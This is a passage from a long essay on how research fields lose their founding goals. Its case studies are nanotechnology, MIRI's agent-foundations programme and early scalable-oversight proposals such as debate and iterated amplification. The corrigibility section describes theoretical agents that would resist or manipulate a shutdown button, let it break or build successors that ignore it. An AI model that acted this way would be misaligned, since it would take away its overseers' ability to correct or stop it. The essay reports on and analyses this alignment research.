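Scientists had begun to use the word "nanotechnology" differently long before this exchange. In October 1987, Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology, which it defined as manufacture and measurement between 0.1 and 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or a few atoms across. Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, think this may have been the first time an academic institution defined the field by size. By 1990 the Foresight Institute was complaining in its newsletter about the "broader, British meaning".

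The new definition included anyone who worked at a small enough scale. Physicists had new microscopes that could show and move single atoms, chemists had fullerenes, and electronics engineers were making ever smaller components. None of this work required assemblers. The journal *Nanotechnology* began publication in 1990, and the US National Science Foundation began funding research under that name the same year.

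In the late 1990s American physicists, chemists and engineers also had a political reason to adopt the word "nanotechnology". Congress was doubling the budget for biomedical research while funding for their fields stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology initiative was one way to get politicians excited about the physical sciences. At a congressional hearing in June 1999 Smalley promised a "golden new era", although he dismissed the idea of self-replicating machines. One physicist recalled that researchers seeking the money had exaggerated "way beyond Drexler".

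President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000 and repeated Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one in his speech. The official definition of nanotechnology, however, covered the understanding and control of matter at scales between about 1 and 100 nanometres. An essay in The New Atlantis (2004) argued that when politicians discussed the industry's potential, they were thinking of molecular manufacturing, not stain-free trousers, and believed they were investing in Drexler's vision.

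The NNI's structure also favoured the broader meaning. It coordinates the research interests of federal agencies, which support many separate projects, and gives out no grants itself. Drexler wrote in 2003 that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could not achieve molecular manufacturing. He wanted a single engineering programme in which teams designed parts to work together.

### How recruitment displaced the goal

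In *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, Grodal and O'Mahony (2017) used nanotechnology to study why fields often fall short of the ambitious goals they form around. They followed five communities and found that the strategies that recruited diverse supporters also helped displace the goal of molecular manufacturing. They call this double effect the duality of field mobilization.

Many earlier studies had examined how people agree on a common goal. Grodal and O'Mahony, quoted in Hudson's *Field mobilization and how little we know…* (2018), argue that the later stages are harder to explain because participants then have to act, and their rhetoric and interests change as they act. Hudson read their article as an account of how the short-term needs of funders and promoters reduced a big dream.

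*Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018), a companion study, covers the early 1980s to 2005 and identifies five communities: futurists, government officials, scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers. The futurists and officials first widened the field's boundaries to gain money and support. The money attracted the other three groups, who claimed to belong, and some of them widened the definition further. The futurists and officials then felt their identity and resources were threatened, and tried to narrow the definition to keep some of the newcomers out.

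The broad definition won allies who would never have joined a project to build assemblers. Agencies then funded work that fitted the definition, so a chemist could apply for nanotechnology money without changing research subject. American universities had about a dozen nanotechnology centres in 2000, and within a few years almost every major university with science departments had a centre or programme. *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (Schummer and Baird, 2004) estimated that nearly all the natural and engineering sciences had become involved, to as much as 10 percent in some disciplines.

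Some of the newcomers were probably enthusiastic about what they had heard. Grodal and Granqvist (2014) found in *Great Expectations* that people's emotional reactions to talk about nanotechnology played an important part in their decisions to join. But Granqvist and Laurila report that in the early 2000s the great majority of scientists doing such research still identified with their old disciplines. They brought their existing aims with them, and because they greatly outnumbered Drexler's followers, those became the aims of the field. One physicist said it was nice to have "something so broad that failure is not an option". Most of these scientists had never shared Drexler's goal, so they did not lose sight of it in the way Merton's officials lost sight of theirs.

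After 2000, scientists also began to push the futurists out. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity, and in 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a best-selling novel about an escaped swarm of tiny machines. Scientists had recently seen Europeans reject genetically modified food and feared a similar reaction to nanotechnology. The biophysicist Steven Block said researchers needed to separate themselves from "the lunatic fringe". The futurists testified to Congress about the dangers in April 2003 but were absent from the NNI's own workshop on the subject that December.

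The Foresight Institute also broadened its agenda. Peterson had complained in 1998 that "wannabes looking for funding" were taking over the institute's terms, and she expected to have to keep inventing new ones. By October 2005, the institute was saying less about self-replication. That month it adopted a new mission, "To ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", which was broad enough that people working on sunscreen or computer chips could have supported it.

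Granqvist and Laurila documented this history separately from Grodal and O'Mahony, interviewing 16 people and analysing 52 issues of the Foresight newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories. This is good evidence of when the meaning of "nanotechnology" changed and who changed it. But all these studies examine the same field, so they can't show whether a narrower definition would have saved the goal or left Drexler with a small institute and no money.

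The studies also differ on how central the futurists were to the field. Grodal counts them as a core community, while Granqvist and Laurila call them a peripheral movement. If they were peripheral, most scientists did not abandon a goal but only borrowed a popular name. Even so, the scientists and their political allies used some of the excitement about that name to raise money.

### Whether the goal was physically unsound

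A simpler explanation is that scientists dropped molecular manufacturing because it could not work. If so, there should be a proof that it was impossible, or a failed attempt, from before the funding moved elsewhere. If recruitment was the main cause, the definition of nanotechnology should have changed before any such proof or failure.

The dates fit recruitment better. The British laboratory defined nanotechnology by size five years before Drexler published his detailed technical case in *Nanosystems*. Smalley's article in *Scientific American* appeared more than a year after Clinton announced the NNI. Hardly anyone had tried to build even the first parts of an assembler. The agenda had not stalled in the sense used here, because Drexler and his colleagues never stopped expecting their approach to work.

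The official review came later still, in response to a 2003 request from Congress to study the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up without a machine to place them, as they do in a growing crystal. The National Research Council's committee decided to consider molecular manufacturing too. It found that the technical arguments used accepted science, but that experiments had not yet demonstrated many of the key ideas. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket and to then-current studies of space elevators.

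But doubts about the physics probably did affect recruitment. Most scientists who had heard of Drexler's ideas in the late 1980s considered them science fiction, which helps explain why those who joined the field later brought other projects. The committee also wrote that Drexler's arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. Even a chemist who accepted all of *Nanosystems* would have had trouble proposing a first experiment, because the tools for building the parts did not exist.

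The evidence therefore suggests that the field turned away from molecular manufacturing before anyone had tested it properly. Scientists acted partly on an informed guess that it would fail, and that guess may still be right about the full-scale factory.

### What the field delivered

PCAST's *Report to the President*, a 2014 review by White House science advisers, put federal spending on nanotechnology at more than $20 billion over 13 years. The advisers thought the money had created "the building blocks of nanoscience", and recommended that the government now set specific grand challenges and help bring products to market.

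Many useful products fit the definition by size. Fatty particles about 100 nanometres across carry the genetic material in the main COVID-19 vaccines, and tiny crystals called quantum dots improve the colours of television screens. Research on both began before Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. This supports the physicist Richard Jones's remark in Soft Machines' *Three things that Synthetic Biology should learn from Nanotechnology* that people sold nanotechnology on its grand vision, but its achievements came largely from the parts with the most continuity with the past.

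### Who still pursues molecular manufacturing

A few groups kept working toward the original goal, usually under new names. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows* describes a roadmap toward atomically precise fabrication, a request for proposals from the Pentagon's research agency, and British grants for machines that build materials molecule by molecule, all within about a year after the National Research Council's review. The Department of Energy's *Radical Tool 3D Atomically Precise Sculpting* describes a later project that aimed to make perfectly sharp microscope tips by mechanosynthesis.

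The most advanced published work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company supported by the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, long-standing advocates of Drexler's goal. The group spent years filing patents instead of publishing papers and released its first experimental results in August 2025, according to *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post on Somewhereville, a team member's blog.

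Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report the clearest demonstration so far. They attach tall molecules to a silicon surface and hold a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule is a tool that carries two carbon atoms under an iodine cap. Hydrogen covers the chip and keeps it from reacting. The researchers then:

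1. remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves a pair of reactive silicon atoms;
2. knock the iodine off a tool, which exposes its carbon;
3. line the tool up with the reactive pair and bring the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, until the carbon bonds to the silicon;
4. pull the surfaces apart, which breaks the bond between the carbon and the tool and leaves the carbon on the chip.

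This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The researchers arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. They also stacked one pair on another to make four-atom chains, and built two such chains side by side. The last and hardest step of that sequence succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

These reactions took place in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, so Smalley was wrong if he meant that mechanical positioning could never control a reaction reliably. His prediction that the list of such reactions would be very short has not yet been disproved, because the group has published only a few kinds. The group also works at four degrees above absolute zero and takes a new image after each small approach to check its progress, whereas Drexler's design required about a million operations a second.

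Errors are another obstacle. At 93 percent per step, only about one attempt in a thousand would get through 100 steps without a mistake, and an object large enough to see contains many trillions of atoms. A practical factory would need far more reliable reactions, or a way to find and repair its errors. Cowie and colleagues write about molecular electronics and quantum devices, and do not mention factories that could make almost anything. Others are trying to automate this kind of work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (September 2026) described an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules to build custom materials.

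## Agent foundations, 2000 to 2026

Agent foundations grew out of a small nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Like the Foresight Institute, MIRI began with a few people preparing for a technology that did not exist yet. It has changed its main aim five times since 2000, and in 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team. Some of the team's members and a few dozen other people still work on agent foundations, mostly without the support of a large institution.

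### From speeding up AI to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Yudkowsky's writings from those years include "Coding a Transhuman AI" and "The Plan to Singularity" (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). When he looked into how an AI would come to have good goals, he concluded that the assumption was completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute had turned to what he called Friendly AI, the problem now known as AI alignment.

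From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly built a community. It held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky started LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI. In 2013 it took its present name and made mathematical research its priority.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the reasons in a research agenda the following year, using chess as an analogy. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly given unlimited time to search, and engineers spent the next half century finding practical approximations. Nobody could write down even an impractical program for alignment, and MIRI wanted to understand the problem well enough to do that first. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Alex Altair, who took up the subject independently in 2022, compares the hoped-for theory with Newton's laws of motion and the mathematical definition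 of computation.

### An agent inside its own world

Textbook decision theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who receives observations and chooses actions but is not part of the game. The most complete theory of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler worlds count for more. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed, and takes the action with the highest weighted average reward across the rest.

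AIXI considers only worlds that a program can simulate. No program can simulate AIXI itself, because it needs unlimited computing power, so none of the worlds it considers contains it. It could not represent that dropping an anvil on its own computer would end its rewards. A real AI runs on a physical machine that it can damage, copy or improve, and is too small to hold a full model of a world that includes itself.

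The agent also has trouble working out what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose a program with access to its own code must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about the result of each choice, then takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. Suppose it proves the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." It then takes the $5, which makes the statement true, because the program never takes the $10 and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

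The program can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if the sentence has a proof, the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, any formal system with enough arithmetic that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. The bad proof therefore exists, and a program that finds it first will choose the smaller bill by valid reasoning.

Copies cause a similar problem. If two identical programs face the same choice in separate rooms, they will choose the same thing. Under standard causal decision theory, each program still treats the other's choice as fixed while it varies its own. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best output for the function that both copies compute. Using this theory requires saying what would follow if a mathematical function had an output it does not have. This is the $5 and $10 problem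 again, and it has no generally accepted solution.

### Trusting a successor

MIRI expected advanced AI systems to rewrite themselves or build better ones. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how a system could know that its successor would keep the same goals. They studied an idealised agent that acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms, that the action is safe.

Suppose an agent wants to build a smarter successor that uses the same axioms, T, and the same rule of taking an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Because the successor is smarter, the agent can't list everything it will do and has to argue in general terms that any action it takes will be safe because T will have proved it safe. This argument assumes that whatever T proves about safety is true. By Löb's theorem, T can establish this for a particular action only if it already proves that the action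 is safe. The agent would therefore have to check every action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

A parent system can still trust a successor with weaker axioms. If it starts from ordinary arithmetic plus 100 layered assumptions, each stating that the system beneath it is reliable, it can approve a successor with 99 of them, which can approve one with 98, and so on until none are left. Each successor must be weaker because of the same limit that blocked Hilbert, who had also wanted to certify a system of reasoning by means no stronger than its own. MIRI's researchers found several technical ways around this limit, all with drawbacks.

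Modern AI systems don't act on proofs, so the obstacle won't stop one from building another. It is more useful as evidence that in 2013 nobody could explain how a reasoner can justifiably trust one at least as capable as itself. Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, still calls this problem his main research programme in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He asks "when can one intelligence trust another?" and includes people deciding whether to trust an AI.

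### What logical induction delivers

Proofs are too strict a standard for most reasoning, so MIRI also looked for a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply one because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The probability that some very distant digit of π is a 7 therefore has to be 0 or 1, even if nobody could ever compute that digit.

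Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed an answer in their 2016 paper *Logical Induction*. They imagine a market in mathematical sentences. A ticket for a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the market's probability that the sentence is true. Each day a slow, reliable process publishes more proved theorems, and traders buy and sell. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast (in polynomial time). It *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome that the theorems published so far still allow. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

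If the market kept charging 30 cents for tickets that pay $1 when a distant digit of π is 7, and one in ten paid out, a trader could sell them and gain an average of 20 cents each. With careful limits on its bets, it could do this forever. The criterion rules this out, so the price has to approach 10 cents long before anyone computes the digits, unless some fast method can predict them better.

"Logical Induction" proves that a computer program can meet the criterion. The program simulates more and more traders, caps each one's losses and combines them into a single large trader. Each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whether the sentences turn out to be true or false. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

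If a market satisfies the logical induction criterion, its prices converge to consistent probabilities, among other good properties. The market also comes to assign high probability to the claim that its own axioms won't produce a contradiction in proofs up to any chosen computable length. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because the market assigns the claim a probability rather than proving it. The result was real progress on self-trust, and probably few other alignment results from the 2010s will hold up as well.

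But the guarantees apply only in the long run, so a market could set nonsensical prices for its first trillion days and still meet the criterion. The program in the proof is also far too slow to run on anything interesting. And logical induction describes beliefs but not choices, so an agent can't use it to work out what would have happened if it had taken the $10.

### Attempts to formalise corrigibility

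An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, including being switched off. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to write down a goal that would make an agent corrigible. Their agent has a shutdown button. It scores points for doing its normal task if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does.

Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps working and 2 if someone presses its shutdown button. It will sacrifice up to 8 points to stop anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 12 points instead, the agent will try to get the button pressed. Armstrong proposed adding a bonus to the shutdown score that always makes the two cases equal. In the first example, a bonus of 8 means the agent expects 10 points either way, so it has no reason to interfere.

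But the bonus also removes any reason to protect the button, so the agent loses nothing by letting it break or by building a successor that ignores it. The agent can also raise its score by choosing when the button gets pressed. For example, a gamble might bring either 0 or 20 points with equal probability, for an average of 10. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the gamble fails, the cases without a press are all worth 20, and the bonus lifts the other cases to 20 as well.

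"Corrigibility" (2015) concluded that no known proposal met all its requirements. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents satisfying some apparently harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, and he proposed dropping one of those conditions. These negative results are useful but much more limited than Gödel's, because they rule out particular designs and leave others open.

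### What "largely failed" referred to

In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme that involved more engineering, and from 2018 it kept most of the work private. In December 2020 Soares, by then executive director, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". People sometimes wrongly quote these words as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations.

In MIRI (2020), Soares describes an attempt to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align, without relying on gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was unsure whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The same update also reports on other research that MIRI had been running in parallel. The two pieces of public work it names as the most interesting of the year both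 belong to agent foundations. They are Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world, and infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel.

Part of the confusion arises because some people use "agent foundations" for any attempt to understand agency from the ground up, a sense that includes the 2017 programme. Secrecy added to it, because outsiders had a two-word verdict and almost no research to compare it with. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside MIRI from checking which of Soares's three explanations is right. Demski later wrote that secret work had left him somewhat burned out, and that the lack of feedback probably slowed the research significantly.

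### MIRI parts with the team

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. Then ChatGPT appeared, and politicians and the public took the risk of human extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would concentrate on persuading governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Most of its researchers had been polled the previous autumn, and their median forecast was that human-level general AI would arrive in nine years. One colleague dissented in a note to the announcement, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at policy.

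The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that its work would yield significant results soon enough. Senior managers had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own money as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. In the newsletter, MIRI praised the team for a true attempt at one of humanity's most crucial challenges. Demski said more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

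A reader of the newsletter found the decision odd, because if MIRI succeeded in getting a halt, research like this would be an obvious use of the extra time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. So the leaders made the decision partly because of the deadline and partly because they had lowered their opinion of the research itself. They have published much less about the second reason than about their forecasts.

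MIRI has kept to its new aim since then. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller in 2025. MIRI spent about $7.1 million that year. By mid-2026, it was running a daily AI news service, publishing governance papers and calling for a global halt.

### The work outside MIRI

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism addresses the problem that AIXI could not solve. A Bayesian reasoner learns reliably if one of its hypotheses describes the true world, but an agent inside a larger world can't form hypotheses that detailed. Kosoy and Appel allow a hypothesis to leave part of the world undescribed. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other digits open. Formally, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best result under the worst distribution in the set. Offered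 either a certain $5 or a bet that pays $10 only if a particular undescribed digit is 1, it takes the $5. Such an agent can learn the regular part of its world and still have guarantees about the rest, though it may be more cautious than its situation requires.

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is about whether an AI would use the same concepts as people. His usual example is a gas. It has an enormous number of molecules, but someone at a distance needs only a few summary figures, such as its temperature, to predict nearly everything that matters there. Wentworth and David Lorell define a *natural latent* as a variable with two properties. Once you know it, learning about one part of the system doesn't help you predict the others, and you can work it out from the system even if one part is missing. They proved that if two agents make the same predictions about the parts, and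 each uses a variable with both properties, either variable can be worked out from the other. If real concepts have these properties, people might be able to find their own concepts inside an AI. The theorem doesn't show that concepts such as "human values" have them.

Altair's research group, Dovetail, works on more basic definitions. In his 2023 agenda, he describes optimisation as steering a system into a small fraction of its possible states, and asks how to measure it. He also asks for a proof that anything able to do this in many different environments must contain a model of its environment. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result of this kind for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Their work suggests that some of the field's questions can attract researchers who were never part of it.

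### Money and meeting places

After leaving MIRI, Demski spent more than a month without a job and asked readers for monthly donations. Others tried to set up an organisation for the whole team, but in mid-2024 it had no agreed leader or agenda. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that it was splitting off its infra-Bayesian research and was hopeful about new money from ARIA, a British government research agency.

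By 2026 the field had regular meetings. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues invited about 35 people to a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March, the third in a series (*Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, 2025). That spring the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) held a month-long seminar for 30 people in a Czech chateau. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) puts the seminar's minimum cost at $179,520 and that of a full year-long fellowship afterwards at about $1.6 million. A private donor paid for the seminar, but in February the organisers were still looking for money for the fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* records a further $79,000 for AFFINE from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. AFFINE hopes eventually to build a hub that supports several research organisations.

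AFFINE's organisers avoided the proxy tasks that displaced larger goals in other fields. They told funders that the fellowship would very likely end without any clearly promising research. One participant recalls in *AFFINE: a retrospective* (2026) that halfway through, the organisers told everyone to stop concentrating on presentable output. This approach protects people who want to think about the hardest questions, but it leaves donors little to judge by. The retrospective reports a participant recommendation score of 9.1 out of 10 for the seminar, but also says that the numbers don't matter.

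Researchers who are free from pressure to publish can still drift toward easier aims. Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research and later served as a mentor at the seminar, warned on the funding page that students escape into reading and coursework. "It's easier to study linear algebra than to try to make progress on alignment," he wrote. This resembles the pattern Merton described, in which a means becomes an end.

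### Help from AI systems

Theorists disagree about how much current AI systems help them. In the LessWrong thread *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a researcher who worked with Lorell wrote that language models were good at finding known facts and writing code, and could sometimes complete a dense but conceptually simple proof, but were "almost always useless" for anything new. Asked later about two newer models, the researcher said that AI had begun to speed up the team's coding dramatically even before those models appeared, but was otherwise still mostly a better search engine. Another person who was testing both models said they were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but had not yet decided whether they helped with new theory.

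Demski was more enthusiastic. He told AFFINE's organisers that with Claude 4.8 he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress", and they found its successor much better still at technical mathematics. An October 2026 post on LessWrong.ru's *Сборщик RSS-лент*, about conflicts between a person's present and future selves, credits AI with substantial help on its mathematics. Human-led work also continues. LessWrong's *Agent foundations* page lists an April 2026 paper by Kosoy, the first in a planned series on predicting sequences.

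These accounts are compatible if models are much better at proving a stated theorem than at deciding which theorems are worth stating. AFFINE's organisers expect that difference to last, so they want to train people to find the right questions. If they are right, AI will speed up work such as Kosoy's more than work such as Altair's, which still lacks its definitions. They may be wrong, since their evidence is a few months of personal experience with systems that improve quickly.

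### The argument over experiments

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (August 2025), Altair tried to explain why his field runs so few experiments. He wrote that he couldn't experiment on powerful agents because they didn't exist, and that existing AI models didn't show the behaviour he wanted to understand. He thought researchers already had enough information about agents and lacked only understanding. His main precedent was Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

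The longest reply came from an anonymous critic, who pointed out that people and somewhat intelligent AI models already exist, and that the models are cheap to test. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the critic argued, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI, which will probably be just as messy. The critic also thought computation might be one of the few intuitive ideas with a neat mathematical form. Altair answered that he constantly checked his assumptions against reality and would test a theory once he had one that made strong claims, though he had not yet produced one after more than three years of work.

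Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, citing Hossenfelder's criticisms. In his view, both fields choose subjects that experiments can't reach, extreme energies in string theory and extreme intelligence in agent foundations. Altair called this a misconception because he wanted a theory that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked for examples, and another researcher, Cole Wyeth, offered one. Wyeth had used the theory behind AIXI to predict that language models would approximate its ideal method of prediction fairly well without special training, and they apparently did. He admitted that the connection was loose.

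The comparison with string theory is unfair in one respect. String theorists can't build a collider the size of a galaxy, but AI systems become more like the agents that agent foundations describes every year. This makes the theory easier to test and leaves researchers with less excuse for not testing it. Altair's claim that existing models don't show the relevant behaviour was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, when AI agents work for days on tasks they plan themselves.

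The commenter aysja defended theory done without experiments by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Turing's machines. The critic replied that such ideas lasted only because people later tested them. Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers. Two other readers pointed out that Turing was answering Hilbert's question in pure mathematics of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement is provable. Altair said he hadn't been very confident about the point.

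The correction matters because it shows two advantages Turing had that Altair lacks. Hilbert had left Turing a precise question, and Turing's definition of computation turned out to be equivalent to others that Alonzo Church and Gödel had reached by different routes. That equivalence was strong evidence, without any experiment, that all three had found the right concept. Agent foundations has several formal descriptions of an agent, but nobody has yet shown that they are equivalent. If they turned out to be, that would answer much of the criticism.

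Mateusz Bagiński, AFFINE's founder, took a middle position. He wrote that it was an open question whether the theory of agents would resemble the theory of computation or the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe and simulate the rest. The critic had also quoted an old argument by Richard Ngo against treating intelligence like physics, and Ngo joined the thread to say that he now held nearly the opposite view.

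### Whose goal changed

MIRI changed its goal more openly than most of the organisations and fields described so far. Since about 2003 its purpose has been to help humanity survive the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It dropped the research as a means of doing this, explained why, and turned to persuading governments, which still serves that purpose. This fits the definition of refocusing if MIRI was right that the research was too slow and that governments could be persuaded, though neither is certain.

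The researchers who left have kept the 2013 goal, at least in outline. Demski still works on trust between agents, and Kosoy still works on learning in a world too large to model. This small group also kept the field's name, while the institution moved on to other work. Roughly the reverse happened in nanotechnology, where newcomers took the name and the money and left the founding goal to a small group.

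Even so, the field's goals show some signs of narrowing. Altair says he isn't aiming for provably safe AI, only for proofs that help people understand how systems behave, and AFFINE counts it as success if more people can think clearly about the problem. Both aims are smaller than producing a theory engineers could build on. It is harder to say whether the field has stalled. Soares and Yudkowsky, who sponsored the team, stopped expecting results in time, while most of the people doing the research kept expecting them. But the remaining researchers chose to stay, so their confidence is weaker evidence than it would be if the doubters had not left.

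## Scalable oversight, 2016 to 2026

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on work that people can't reliably judge unaided. It is a practical counterpart to Abram Demski's question of when one intelligence can trust another. Research on it developed mostly inside large AI companies. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. The proposal included a mathematical argument that honest debaters would win. Since then, some researchers have worked to repair that argument, while others have measured whether debate helps judges choose the right answer.

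### From costly feedback to work beyond human ability

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues listed scalable oversight among five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They imagined a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep any mobile phones it finds on the floor. Its owner could say whether anything valuable had gone missing but would not want to answer after every item, so the robot would have to learn from a few answers. A person could always judge the robot's work, and the only difficulty was the time this would take.

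Within two years, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were writing about work that no person could judge, however much they were paid. Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, gives an example in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If an AI system writes a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment, people who don't understand the science can't give it useful feedback. This became the usual meaning of "scalable oversight", as in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Under the same name, the goal became more ambitious, the reverse of what happened in nanotechnology. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* page now classes it as AI control, research on limiting the harm untrusted systems can do, and notes that people used to count it as alignment.

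### Breaking hard questions into easier ones

Developers usually train a language model on human feedback by asking people to compare pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer convincing wrong answers, the language model learns to give them. In 2018, researchers proposed several ways to help people judge better.

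Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed *iterated amplification*:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard for the current model and splits it into easier ones.
2. The model answers the easier questions, and the person combines its answers into one.
3. Developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly.
4. The person starts again with the improved model, which can now handle harder parts of harder questions.

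If this method works, the model becomes more capable while a person stays in charge of every step. It fails if some hard questions can't be split, or if small errors from each round of training accumulate. The first experiments didn't test whether people could split questions, because a program did the splitting for puzzles such as finding the shortest route through a network.

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which splits up the evaluation instead of the question. Suppose an AI system designs a computer chip that no engineer can assess as a whole. Developers first use ordinary human feedback to train simpler systems that estimate the chip's speed, predict its heat output and look for security flaws. An engineer then uses these systems to judge the design, and the developers train the chip-designing system on those judgements. OpenAI tried something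 similar in 2021, when it trained a model to summarise passages of a book, then summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could check each step against a short text. Readers of the books rated about 5 percent of the final summaries as highly as the average human-written summary.

Both proposals assume that people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces. Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, set out to test this idea, which it called *factored cognition*. In 2018 and 2019 it paid people to work on reading and programming problems in short turns, with each person seeing only a fragment of the problem or the notes of whoever had worked on it before. These experiments never convincingly showed that a team working this way could solve problems its members could not solve alone.

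As language models improved, Ought turned to building Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts their results. Its leaders argued that Elicit would show how to supervise a system's reasoning step by step instead of rewarding only its final answers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. This change could reasonably be called refocusing, because Ought explained the connection publicly and Elicit did divide literature reviews into separate steps. But Elicit's users can check most of its output by opening the papers, so its success is weak evidence that this kind of supervision would work on questions nobody can check. Ought neither confirmed nor refuted its original hypothesis.

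### Debate and the 2018 complexity argument

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in May 2018. Two copies of an AI system defend different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train both copies to win. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that training would favour honesty.

They supported this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Suppose Alice claims that White can force a win in a board game that lasts 40 moves, with 30 choices at each. There are about 10⁵⁹ possible games, far too many for a judge to examine. But Alice can name White's first move, Bob can name the best reply, and so on until the game ends. The judge then only has to see who won. Alice can win whatever Bob does if her claim is true, and Bob can defeat her if it is false.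 If both play perfectly, the judge can therefore settle the claim by checking one game.

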